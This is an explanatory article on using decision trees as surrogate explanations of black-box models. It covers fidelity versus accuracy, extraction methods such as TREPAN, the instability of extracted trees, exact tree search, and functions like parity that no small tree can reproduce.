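# When decision trees cannot mimic a black-box model: surrogate explanations and inherently interpretable models

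## What a surrogate explanation is and what it is meant to do

A surrogate explanation is a simple model, often a decision tree, that copies the outputs of a complicated one so that a person can read it instead. Lenders, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models whose computation nobody can follow, and the people who build these models or are affected by their decisions want to know what the outputs depend on.

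A model is a black box when people can observe its outputs but cannot follow how it arrives at them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two reasons this happens. The function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, as with a deep neural network, or its owner may keep it secret. Disclosing the function would solve only the second problem. In either case, an outsider has at best query access, which means they can feed in any input they choose and record the output.

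*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which a readable copy of a model might have helped. In the 1970s and 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a computer program that made no reference to ethnicity. The program still put women and members of ethnic minorities at a disadvantage, because surnames and places of birth served as proxies for the missing information. A test on place of birth would have been hard to overlook in a readable copy. A readable model may also reveal a relationship in the data that no scientist had noticed.

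### How a tree reaches an output

A decision tree applies a sequence of tests to an input. The result of each test determines the next one, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Suppose a lender records three features of each applicant: the number of late payments in the past two years, monthly income, and monthly payments on existing debts. A small tree for the lending decision has four leaves.

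| Late payments | Monthly income | Monthly debt payments | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | not tested | not tested | refuse |
| fewer than 3 | 3,000 or more | not tested | approve |
| fewer than 3 | below 3,000 | 500 or less | approve |
| fewer than 3 | below 3,000 | above 500 | refuse |

The size of a tree is its number of leaves, here four. Its depth is the largest number of tests on any path from the first test (the root) to a leaf, here three.

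An applicant with one late payment, an income of 2,400 and debt payments of 700 ends at the last leaf. The path reads as a rule: if late payments are fewer than three, and income is below 3,000, and debt payments exceed 500, then refuse. People accept this as a reason because it gives conditions that suffice for the refusal whatever else is true of the applicant, and because it shows what would have changed the result. With debt payments of 500, the same person gets the loan. For someone with four late payments, the path is shorter and doesn't include income. The path gives a reason for the tree's output, but the tree's readability doesn't establish whether people with low incomes really default more often.

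Every test in this tree compares one feature with a threshold. Such tests are called axis-aligned because each one cuts the space of possible applicants parallel to one of its axes. An oblique test compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. The difference matters when the boundary between approval and refusal is slanted. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed a quarter of their income. One oblique test captures this policy exactly by approving applicants whose income minus four times their debt payments is at least zero. An axis-aligned tree has to approximate it by dividing income into bands and setting one debt-payment threshold in each. With a threshold of 625 for incomes between 2,000 and 3,000, the tree wrongly approves an applicant who earns 2,100 and pays 600. Halving the width of the bands halves the total area of such mistakes but doubles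 the number of leaves.

Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg describe this approximation as a staircase in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*. An oblique tree avoids the staircase, but they point out that it may contain more information even with fewer leaves, because each test is more complex. A loan officer can still explain a test on "income minus four times debt payments", but not one on a weighted sum of thirty features.

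### The tree as a copy

So far the tree has been the lender's own decision procedure. Suppose the lender instead uses a neural network, and the tree is a surrogate for it. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build such a tree. The lender runs a collection of inputs, which may or may not be the network's training data, through the network and records each output. The lender then trains a tree on these pairs, using the network's outputs in place of the true answers.

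The tree now has two scores. Its accuracy is the share of inputs on which it gives the true answer, in this case whether the borrower would repay. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which its output matches the network's. *Am I Building a White Box Agent* notes that Andrews and colleagues listed the two as separate criteria in a 1995 framework for judging rules extracted from neural networks. For models that output a number instead of a class, researchers replace the share of matches with a measure of fit such as R², the proportion of variance that the copy reproduces. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) compute R² twice for each explanation, against the true outcome and against the black box's output.

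Measuring accuracy requires known outcomes, but fidelity can be measured with only query access to the model, even on invented applicants. The figure can mislead, though, because it depends on which inputs the tester chooses and how the outputs are distributed. If the network approves 95% of applicants, a tree with a single leaf that approves everyone has a fidelity of 95% and explains nothing. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists computing fidelity separately for each class as one remedy for imbalanced data. The one-leaf tree then scores 100% on approvals and 0% on refusals.

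### What accuracy and fidelity imply about each other

It is tempting to think that a tree as accurate as the network must be doing what the network does. Take 100 applicants, each of whom either will or will not repay, and let the network and the tree both be wrong about 10 of them. If they are wrong about the same 10, their outputs match on all 100, because with two classes there is only one wrong answer to give. If they are wrong about different people, their outputs differ on 20. Two models that are each 90% accurate may therefore agree on anything from 80% to 100% of inputs. In general, with error rates a and b, and with m for the share of inputs on which both models err,

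fidelity = 1 − a − b + 2m.

Accuracy fixes a and b. It leaves m open.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove the same limit in terms of disagreement. A model as accurate as the best one can conflict with it on a share of cases no larger than twice the error rate. Models can reach this limit. In the paper's example, 100 points are split into four groups of 25, and each of four classifiers gets a different group wrong. All four are 75% accurate, and any two of them differ on 50 points. Similarly accurate models also conflict on real data. In records of criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica collected, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one conflicted with it on over 17% of the people.

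Two models will also agree on some cases by chance. If their accuracies are A and B and they err independently, their expected agreement is AB + (1 − A)(1 − B), which is 82% for two models that are each 90% accurate. A fidelity of 82% would then be no evidence that one model copies the other. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) examines whether people and image-recognition networks make the same mistakes, and corrects for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

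The correction changes how one reads real results. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, which introduced the tree-extraction algorithm TREPAN, describes a network trained to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. The network was 90.6% accurate and the extracted tree 87.6%, yet they agreed on only 85.7% of test examples. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 80.5%, so kappa is roughly 0.27. On a heart-disease task, the network and tree were less accurate (84.5% and 81.8%), but they agreed on 94.1% of examples, and kappa is about 0.79. The heart-disease tree therefore copies its network much more closely than the promoter tree does, although its predictions are less accurate.

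In the other direction the link is firmer. Wherever the black box is right and the tree matches it, the tree is right too. If the black box has accuracy A and the tree has fidelity F, then even if every mismatch falls on an input that the black box gets right, the tree keeps an accuracy of at least A + F − 1. A tree with 95% fidelity to a 90% accurate network is at least 85% accurate. (It could also reach 95%, if every mismatch happened to correct one of the network's errors.)

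The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because a simple model trained directly on the data might also have reached 87%. A good network beats a simple model by only a few points, and a surrogate can lose that advantage in the cases where it disagrees with the network. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found this with networks that predict numbers. Surrogates could match the network closely and still lose its advantage over simpler models. In several cases they predicted worse than a plain linear model fitted to the data.

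How much fidelity a tree needs depends on what the reader will use it for. Rudin argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which tenth, one cannot trust any of them. In the discussion of *One way to think about ML transparency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a participant asked what a network that matches its tree on 85–90% of test examples is doing on the rest, and whether one needs to know. A reader who wants only a rough picture of which features matter may not need to know. But if a person's loan application is among the rest, the tree explains a decision that the network did not make.

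### Restricting the decision-maker and restricting the explanation

Calls to "use interpretable models" can mean either of two rules, which people often confuse. A regulator could restrict the model itself, by requiring that every model used for loan decisions be one a person can follow, such as a small decision tree or a short list of rules. Or the regulator could restrict only the form of the explanation, by letting lenders use any model as long as they provide a small decision tree to explain it.

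Guidotti and colleagues define the corresponding technical problems separately. In what they call transparent box design, a method receives a dataset and returns a readable predictor. In black box model explanation, it receives a dataset and a black box, and returns a readable predictor that must mimic the black box. Restricting the decision-maker may reduce accuracy, but fidelity is never in question because the model is its own explanation. Restricting only the explanation leaves the decision-maker's accuracy unchanged, but there may be no permitted explanation that is faithful.

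The arithmetic above shows why evidence about one rule does not carry over to the other. Suppose that no small tree agrees with a certain 90% accurate network on more than 85% of inputs. This network then cannot meet the rule that every model must come with a faithful small tree. There may still be a small tree that is 90% accurate at the task itself, because such a tree could agree with the network on as few as 80% of inputs. That tree would explain the network poorly, but it could replace the network with no loss of accuracy. Conversely, finding an accurate small tree for a task does not show how the network that currently does the task reaches its outputs.

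One can also judge each rule separately. Rudin would restrict the decision-maker when the stakes are high. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin would restrict neither the decision-maker nor the explanation. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), they suggest trying several families of explanation on the same model and keeping the most faithful.

### How large a tree a person can follow

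Both rules depend on the decision tree being readable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that being a tree does not by itself make a model readable. The strictest sense of transparency he considers is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed to produce the output. He notes that for trees this can mean either following a single prediction or going through the whole model. If every test has two answers, each additional level of depth can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth 12 may have 4,096 of them. Any single applicant still passes through at most 12 tests, which a clerk could do by hand in a minute. But finding out whether one more late payment can ever turn a refusal into an approval requires comparing paths across the entire tree, and reading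 4,096 paths once, at ten seconds each, takes more than eleven hours.

A person can therefore simulate a single decision of a tree with thousands of leaves, but not the whole model. Each test in the tree still has a plain meaning, a weaker property that Lipton calls decomposability. However, a surrogate is supposed to let people understand how the black box behaves on all inputs, and short paths are not enough for that. Lipton even suggests that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

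It is uncertain how large an explanation can be before people can no longer understand it. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which users found 41 rules overwhelming, and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050 rules. Guidotti and colleagues found no study in their survey that measured how long people take to understand an explanation. Researchers mostly cap the number of leaves or levels in a tree instead. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable methods, keeps its standard decision trees simulatable by limiting their maximum depth. Such a cap is a crude stand-in for comprehension, but it makes the problem precise.

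With a cap in place, readability and fidelity begin to trade off. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) defines the aim as minimising the sum of two terms, one for the surrogate's unfaithfulness on the inputs that matter and one for its complexity, with a weight that sets how much fidelity the reader will give up for a simpler model. On easy problems the trade-off is small. In a toy example with two features, Poyiadzi and colleagues show a tree with seven leaves and a depth of five that matches a black box on 92% of points. But in the experiments of *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), the fidelity of axis-aligned trees levelled off or fell once the neural network they were copying had more than two or three layers, even though they only had to copy it near a single input.

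A tree can stand in for a black box only if some tree within the size limit reproduces the black box's outputs with the required fidelity. When such a tree exists, the remaining work is to find it. For some functions none exists, and one has to change the size limit, the kind of test the tree uses, the range of inputs the explanation covers, or the decision to use a black box at all.

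## How a decision tree is extracted from a black box

The simplest way to extract a tree is to train a standard tree-learning program on the black box's outputs instead of the true answers. This takes a few lines of code. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying explanations, builds a surrogate tree for a neural network this way and limits the tree to a depth of 3.

Standard programs such as CART and C4.5 grow a tree from the root down. At each node they try every available test, score how well it separates the classes, keep the best one and repeat on each branch. Computer scientists call these programs greedy because they never revise an earlier test. A common score is the drop in Gini impurity, the probability that two inputs drawn at random from a node have different outputs.

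This procedure runs short of data as it descends the tree. If 400 training examples split evenly at every test, a node four tests down has only 25 left for choosing the next test. Someone learning from real outcomes must accept this or collect more cases, but someone copying a black box can also invent inputs and have the black box label them. Craven and Shavlik designed TREPAN around this possibility in 1995.

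### TREPAN step by step

TREPAN also begins by labelling the training examples with the network's outputs. The tree starts as a single leaf. The algorithm then repeatedly picks a leaf, gathers enough examples there, and replaces the leaf with a test that leads to two new leaves.

To pick the leaf, TREPAN computes a priority for each one:

priority = reach × (1 − fidelity).

Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that end up at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the tree matches the network. Multiplying reach by one minus fidelity gives the estimated share of all inputs that the tree currently gets wrong at that leaf. Suppose 60% of applicants reach leaf A, where the tree matches the network 95% of the time, and 10% reach leaf B, where it matches 60% of the time. Leaf A accounts for mismatches on 3% of all applicants and leaf B for 4%, so TREPAN expands B first.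 Conventional programs finish one branch before they start the next. The order matters when the tree's size is limited, because it determines which parts of the network's behaviour the tree covers at all.

To choose the next test at a leaf, TREPAN uses at least 1,000 examples that satisfy all the tests on the path to that leaf. If there are too few real examples, it generates more, and the network labels them. It draws the value of each feature separately, from a distribution estimated from the training data. At a leaf for applicants with fewer than three late payments and an income below 3,000, it would draw 0, 1 or 2 late payments in proportion to how often each occurs, then an income below 3,000, then any level of debt payments.

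TREPAN first looks for the best test on a single feature, then tries to expand it into an "m-of-n" test, which an input passes if it meets at least m of n listed conditions. For a lender's model, the test might require at least two of three conditions: three or more late payments, income below 3,000, and debt payments above 500. An ordinary tree would need five tests and six leaves to express the same rule. TREPAN adds one condition at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one, and continues as long as the score improves. If a test can be passed in more than one way, its features cannot appear in another such test further down the same path, because finding an input that satisfies the whole path could then become a hard problem.

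A new leaf stays a leaf if the network gives nearly all inputs there the same output. TREPAN keeps querying the network until it establishes with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs at the leaf belong to one class. If the leaf fails this check, it joins the queue for expansion. Growth also stops when the tree reaches a maximum number of internal nodes (nodes that hold a test). Craven and Shavlik set this maximum at 15, the number in a complete tree with four levels of tests. TREPAN doesn't examine the network's internals, so it works on any model that accepts queries.

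### What the extracted trees achieved

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters in DNA, finding the stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and classifying members of the US Congress from their voting records. The voting records left out the one vote that would have made the last task easy. All accuracy and fidelity figures come from test examples not used in training.

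| Task | Features | Examples | Network accuracy | Extracted tree accuracy | Ordinary tree (C4.5) accuracy | Extracted tree fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 303 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 57 | 468 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 64 | 20,000 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 15 | 435 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

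The extracted trees were more accurate than the ordinary ones on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. An algorithm that learned trees with m-of-n tests directly from the data also did worse than TREPAN on all four tasks, so those tests do not account for the advantage. The extracted trees were also small, averaging between 9 and 12 tests. For protein coding, C4.5's trees had 155 tests and TREPAN's had 10. Counting every condition inside an m-of-n test raises TREPAN's figure to 36, and on promoters it makes TREPAN's trees larger than C4.5's, with about 24 conditions compared with about 11.

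A fidelity of 85.7% means that for one DNA sequence in seven, the promoter tree explains an output that the network did not produce. The reader can't tell from the tree which sequences these are. The error rates are 9.4% for the network and 12.4% for the tree, so by the formula fidelity = 1 − a − b + 2m, both are wrong on only about 3.8% of sequences. The tree therefore repeats roughly 40% of the network's errors, compared with 90% for the heart-disease tree. Someone who studied the promoter tree to learn why the network fails would mostly be studying errors that only the tree makes.

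These networks were small, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. Craven and Shavlik still expected that in some domains only a very large tree would describe a network with high fidelity, so they included the size limit to let users keep the tree readable. But the limit does not fully explain the promoter result. Those trees averaged 9.2 tests, well below the limit of 15, so in at least some runs growth stopped because every leaf had passed the purity check. TREPAN runs that check on generated inputs, so a leaf can be 95% pure on random strings of DNA letters and still group together real sequences that the network classifies differently.

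### Which inputs the tree is trained and tested on

TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it ignores correlations between features. Even if people with low incomes rarely carry large debts, TREPAN will still generate applicants who earn 800 a month and pay 3,000 a month on their loans. The network produces an output for these applicants, though its training data included no one like them, and the tree may use some of its few tests to reproduce that output.

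The choice of inputs affects the tree through the priority formula. In the example above, TREPAN expanded leaf B because 10% of applicants reached it. If only 5% of inputs reach B under a different sampling method, its priority falls from 4% to 2%, and TREPAN expands leaf A first. If the size limit allows only one more test, the two sampling methods produce different trees from the same network.

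The fidelity score also depends on the inputs. Suppose a tree fails only on applicants with low incomes and large debts, who make up 2% of real applicants and 20% of generated ones. Its fidelity is then 98% on real applicants and 80% on generated ones. A bank that wants to describe how its network treats ordinary customers needs the 98% figure, while the 80% figure is more useful to an auditor looking for strange behaviour on unusual cases. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), which deals with surrogates for single predictions, treats the distribution used to fit a surrogate and the one used to score it as separate choices.

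Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, made the dependence on the input distribution explicit. They fit a distribution P to the training inputs, using a mixture of bell curves that can capture some of the dependence between features. For a black box f and a region C of the input space, they define the weighted impurity

H(C) = (1 − Σ Pr[f(x) = y | C]²) × Pr[C],

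where the sum runs over the possible outputs y and all probabilities are under P. The gain from a test is the impurity of the node minus the impurities of its two branches. The "exact greedy tree" is the tree that results from choosing the test with the highest gain every time, with unlimited samples. Since P enters every term, a black box has no greedy tree of its own, only one for each distribution of inputs.

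Their algorithm estimates this tree by sampling directly from the part of P that satisfies the tests on the path to each node. An older method draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that do not reach the node. If one input in a thousand reaches a node, that method needs about a million draws to collect a thousand examples. Bastani and colleagues prove that, with enough samples per node, their extracted tree agrees with the exact greedy tree on as large a share of inputs as desired, provided that no two tests tie for the highest gain. The theorem does not guarantee that the greedy tree agrees with the black box.

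The extra samples helped in practice, giving the algorithm higher fidelity than CART on held-out real data in all twelve comparisons, though often only slightly. For random forests trained to classify breast cancers, it scored 0.957 and CART scored 0.945, where 1 is perfect. The gap was wider for a forest trained on prostate cancer data from 97 patients (0.900 against 0.818), where CART had few examples to learn from.

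When a model controls a system, the obvious way to collect inputs is to record the system as it runs. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) records 100,000 pairs of situation and action from 1,000 runs of a group of neural controllers and fits CART trees to them. These recordings contain only situations that the neural controllers reached. A tree that replaces the controllers may make a small mistake and reach a situation that the recordings don't cover. A method called VIPER addresses this problem by also collecting situations that the tree itself reaches. The size of the trees in the 2026 paper also matches Craven and Shavlik's expectation. Each tree has about 1,800 tests at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20.

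### Repeated extraction gives different trees

Because the inputs are generated at random, the same network can also yield very different trees. Suppose late payments and income separate the network's approvals from its refusals almost equally well. One sample of generated applicants can produce a tree with late payments at the root, and the next can produce one with income there. Every later test depends on the root, so the two trees may have little in common further down.

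Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, point out that this instability matters more for some uses than for others. A tree that replaces the black box and makes the decisions itself is a correct account of those decisions, even if its structure is partly due to chance. But a tree whose structure changes with every run is a poor guide for people who want to learn about the black box.

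Their remedy is to keep generating inputs at each node until the choice of test is unlikely to change. After n inputs, a statistical test estimates the probability p that a fresh sample would favour the runner-up over the current best test. If p is above a tolerance α, the sample has to grow to about

n′ = n × (z(α) / z(p))²,

where z(q) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability q. With a tolerance of 10% and 1,000 inputs so far, a p of 30% calls for about 6,000 inputs. A p of 45%, which is close to a coin toss, calls for about 104,000. When there are several rival tests, the method adds up their probabilities.

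To measure the effect, Zhou and colleagues trained one random forest (a model that combines the votes of many trees, here 200) on each of eight data sets. They extracted 100 trees from each forest using a fixed sample nine times the size of the training data, and another 100 using the adaptive method, which could generate up to 500,000 inputs per node. All trees had at most five levels of tests. Two trees counted as the same only if every feature and every threshold matched.

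| Data set | Distinct trees in 100, fixed sample | Distinct trees in 100, adaptive sample | Copies of the most common adaptive tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Car evaluation | 70 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate model crashes | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
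| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |

With the fixed sample, nearly every extraction produced a different tree. These unstable trees still agreed with the forest about as often as the stable ones did, on roughly 80% of inputs or more. A good fidelity score is therefore not evidence that a second extraction would produce the same explanation.

The depression data come from 836 people who answered 88 questions each. The most common tree asks a patient at most five of the questions and gives the same answer as the forest 90% of the time, but some of its tests still needed the full 500,000 generated inputs for stability. Zhou and colleagues also found that the forest's outputs varied within each leaf by more than chance, which means that the forest contained structure that five levels of tests had not captured.

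A deeper tree might capture the rest, but stabilisation can fail as depth increases. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, compare whole trees instead of single tests. Their method grows 100 candidate trees on separate generated samples, groups those that use the same features in the same positions, and enlarges the sample until the best group is clearly ahead or the sample reaches 100,000. On mammography data, the most common structure for trees with three levels of tests appeared in 44% of runs without stabilisation and in all 100 runs with it. On breast cancer data, the most common structure's share rose from 11% to 94%, but at seven levels stabilisation did not make the structure more consistent.

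The reason is the number of candidate trees. With 30 features, there are about 22 billion ways to assign features to the 7 tests of a complete three-level tree. A complete seven-level tree has 127 tests, and the number of assignments has 188 digits. Many of these trees match the black box almost equally well, and distinguishing them would take more generated inputs than anyone can process. The failure is more significant because this experiment ignored differences in thresholds, which the 2018 counts included.

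Even for shallow trees, reproducibility depends on the set-up. When Zhou, Xu and Hooker ran the 2018 method on the breast cancer data with three levels of tests and a cap of 100,000 inputs, the most common tree appeared in only 14% of runs. In the original experiment, with a cap of 500,000, the most common tree had appeared in 69%. Most of the 2022 experiments generated inputs by adding small random changes to real examples. Drawing every feature independently instead made three-level trees more reproducible, because it explores more of the input space and so reveals more differences between candidates. But some of those differences may lie in combinations of features that never occur in practice, so the more stable explanation may also be less relevant.

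Counting different tree structures can overstate how much the trees disagree. If a network approves an applicant only when two conditions hold, a tree can test them in either order and compute the same function. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) finds that standard measures of feature importance can differ greatly between such trees. A reader who assumes the root tests the most important feature would be misled by either tree.

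### Greedy extraction today and exact search

Most extraction in 2025 and 2026 still uses greedy programs, often without generated inputs. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve ways to turn a forest into something readable, on 67 benchmark data sets and 11 simulations. No method was best on every criterion. For classification, the method with the strongest overall results on the benchmarks selects rules from the forest's own trees. For predicting numbers, the strongest was SLIM, which grows a tree with a simple formula in each leaf instead of a constant. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) had compared SLIM with three related algorithms and concluded that the choice depends on what the user needs. A tree with formulas in its leaves can need fewer leaves,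 but each leaf takes longer to read.

In the three simulations of the 2026 comparison that involved classification, two kinds of tree ranked best on average for agreement with the forest. One was a CART tree trained on the forest's outputs, and the other was a CART tree trained on the true answers, without using the forest. Three simulations are thin evidence, and these trees had at most about ten leaves. Still, the result should worry anyone who relies on the simple recipe, because when a tree is that small and is trained only on the original training inputs, copying the black box may add little to what the tree would have learned from the true answers.

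The way the black box's output is recorded also affects how closely a surrogate matches it. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), the black box was a neural controller that assigns probabilities to actions, and the labels were three randomly drawn actions for each situation. A tree with 100 leaves matched the controller's preferred action in 78.3% of test situations. A forest of 100 much larger trees, trained on the same labels, matched it in only 63.3%, probably because the forest averaged over the conflicting labels while the small tree predicted the most frequent ones.

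The best score for growing the tree can depend on what the surrogate is meant to explain. *ShapShift* (2026) uses surrogates to explain why a model's average prediction differs between two populations, and notes that Gini impurity does not measure success at this task. Trees grown with a score designed for this task left less of the difference unexplained at every tree size. The improvement was moderate on credit data and very large on diabetes data.

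Greedy growth chooses each test for its immediate benefit, and this remains a weakness even with a better score. Suppose a black box outputs yes when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is present, and all four combinations are equally common. A tree with four leaves can copy it perfectly. But splitting first on either feature leaves yes and no equally common on both branches, so the gain is zero, and a greedy program may well start with an irrelevant feature that shows a chance pattern in the sample.

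Exact methods search over whole trees instead. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes the usual approach, branch and bound. The solver divides the possible trees into groups, for instance by the test at the root, and computes a limit on how good the best tree in each group could be. If it has already found a tree better than that limit, it discards the group without searching it. Many solvers also store the solutions to smaller problems. For example, the applicants with few late payments and a low income are the same people whichever of the two tests comes first, so the solver needs to find the best subtree for them only once.

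To explain a black box with such a solver, one only has to replace the true labels with the black box's predictions. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, observe that existing solvers for optimal trees can then find the best trade-off between the surrogate's fidelity and its complexity, within limits such as a maximum depth. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) also predicts that exact algorithms will make trees more useful as surrogates. Most of the measured benefit so far is in ordinary prediction, where studies reviewed by Vidal and Ferry report that optimal trees are a few percentage points more accurate than greedy ones.

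Searching for an optimal tree is still slow because the problem is computationally hard and the work grows quickly with the number of features and thresholds. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) describes a method that searches exactly over the upper levels of the tree and builds the lower ones greedily. The method does not guarantee the best tree, but it runs much faster and usually comes close.

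An optimal surrogate is optimal only for the inputs on which the solver compared the trees. For random forests, Vidal and Ferry describe a method without this limit. Vidal and Schiffer introduced it in 2020 as an exact version of "born-again trees", an approximate method that Breiman and Shang proposed in 1996. The algorithm uses the forest's thresholds to divide the input space into regions where the forest's output is constant. It then constructs the smallest single tree that gives the same output everywhere, so fidelity is 100% by construction. However, the method needs access to the forest's internals, and even the smallest such tree may be far too large to read.

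Even when a tree is optimal, other small trees can copy the black box about as well. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that lists almost all of the Rashomon set, the small trees whose performance is close to the best, with far less time and memory than earlier methods. They apply it to trees that predict real outcomes. Given a black box's outputs as labels, it could list almost all the small trees that copy the black box about equally well and show which features they all use.

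Exact search can also help explain why a tree fails to match a black box. When a greedy tree with 16 leaves matches a network on only 85% of inputs, the search may have missed a better tree, or no tree of that size may do better. If an exact solver finishes its search on a large sample of inputs, any remaining disagreement comes from a mismatch between the network's function and small trees with that kind of test, not from a poor search.

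## Functions that no small decision tree can reproduce

Without a limit on size, a decision tree can copy any function of yes/no features. A tree that tests all n features on every path has depth n and 2^n leaves, one for each possible input. Each leaf can hold the black box's output for that input. With 20 features, the tree has 1,048,576 leaves. Its fidelity is perfect, but it only lists the black box's output for every input.

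Most functions need a tree not much smaller than this table. There are 2^(2^n) functions of n yes/no features, but fewer than (8n)^s trees with s leaves, counting every shape, choice of tests and set of outputs. For 20 features, trees with up to 140,000 leaves can therefore reproduce only a vanishingly small share of all functions. We can conclude little about trained models from this count, because they are not picked at random from all functions. But several very simple functions that a model could plausibly compute also need enormous trees.

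### A neural network written out as a tree

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to turn a neural network into a decision tree with exactly the same outputs. The construction is easiest to follow for networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

A unit in the first layer is "on" when a weighted sum of the features is positive, so checking whether it is on is an oblique test. Each unit that is on passes its sum along unchanged, and the others contribute nothing. Once it is known which first-layer units are on, the inputs to the second layer are therefore also weighted sums of the original features. Checking whether a second-layer unit is on is another oblique test, with weights that depend on the earlier results. The same reasoning applies up to the last layer, so each leaf of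 the tree holds a linear formula for the output.

The tree has one level of tests for every hidden unit, so a network with h hidden units becomes a tree of depth h with up to 2^h leaves. Aytekin notes that 64 units in the first layer alone give 2^64 branches, about 18 billion billion.

Many of these branches are impossible to reach. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute x² from x, and wrote it out as a tree with 16 leaves. One branch tests whether x is below 0.32 after an earlier test has found that x is below −1.16, so the answer is always yes. Removing such branches left a tree with five leaves, which shows that the network approximates the curve with five straight pieces. The ends of these pieces are not symmetric around zero, so the network had not learned the symmetry of x². The two outermost pieces continue as straight lines forever, so the error grows without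 limit outside the training range.

Pruning works this well only when there are few features. In a plane, 64 straight lines create at most 2,081 regions, so the tree for a network with two features and one layer of 64 units needs at most 2,081 leaves. With 30 features, the same 64 units can create about 6.5 billion billion regions. A trained network may use far fewer, but the construction doesn't guarantee this. Each test in the tree is also a weighted sum of all the features, so even a single test is hard to read. If the units respond smoothly instead of bending sharply, an exact tree needs infinitely many branches.

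*Locally Constant Networks*, by Jaakkola and Lee, shows that the construction also works in reverse. M hidden units are enough to represent an oblique tree with 2^M leaves, because the branches share parameters. A network can therefore compactly store a tree that is too large to write out. The exact tree gives up the limit on size, which was the reason for wanting a tree, although Aytekin presents the equivalence as a step towards making black-box networks understandable.

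### Parity

The parity function outputs yes when an odd number of features are yes. The light switches on a staircase work this way, since flipping any one of them turns the lamp on or off, whatever the positions of the others.

Suppose a tree reaches a leaf after testing 19 of 20 features. The two inputs that reach this leaf differ only in the untested feature, so parity gives them opposite outputs and the leaf's prediction is correct for only one of them. A leaf reached after fewer tests covers more inputs, but they still fall into pairs that differ in a single untested feature. A leaf's prediction is therefore correct for exactly half of its inputs unless its path tests every feature, in which case the leaf covers only one input.

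Let u be the number of leaves that cover a single input. If all inputs are equally likely, the tree is right on at most those u inputs and half of the remaining 2^n − u, so

fidelity ≤ 1/2 + u / 2^(n+1).

A tree with a fidelity of 1/2 + g needs at least 2g × 2^n leaves for n features. For 20 features and 90% fidelity, g is 0.4 and the tree needs about 839,000 leaves, four-fifths as many as the full table has rows. A tree with 1,000 leaves reaches at most 50.05% fidelity. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) makes this argument for trees that predict true labels, and it holds unchanged for trees that copy a black box.

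Yet parity is a simple function. Its rule fits in one sentence, and a person could apply it to 20 features in a few seconds. Even a tree can express it compactly if its tests may add up features. The number of yes features lies between 0 and 20, and a test such as "are at least 11 features yes?" is an oblique test with all weights equal to one. Five such tests are enough to find the exact number, so an oblique tree with 21 leaves and a depth of 5 computes parity perfectly. The 839,000 leaves are needed only when the tree tests one feature at a time, so they are not evidence that the function is hard to explain.

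The bound also assumes that every combination of features is equally common. If only three of the 20 features vary among real inputs, an axis-aligned tree with eight leaves reproduces parity exactly on those inputs.

### Slanted boundaries and sums

In parity, no feature helps predict the output until one knows all the others. Axis-aligned trees also have trouble with scoring models, even though each feature in these models pushes the result in the same direction regardless of the rest.

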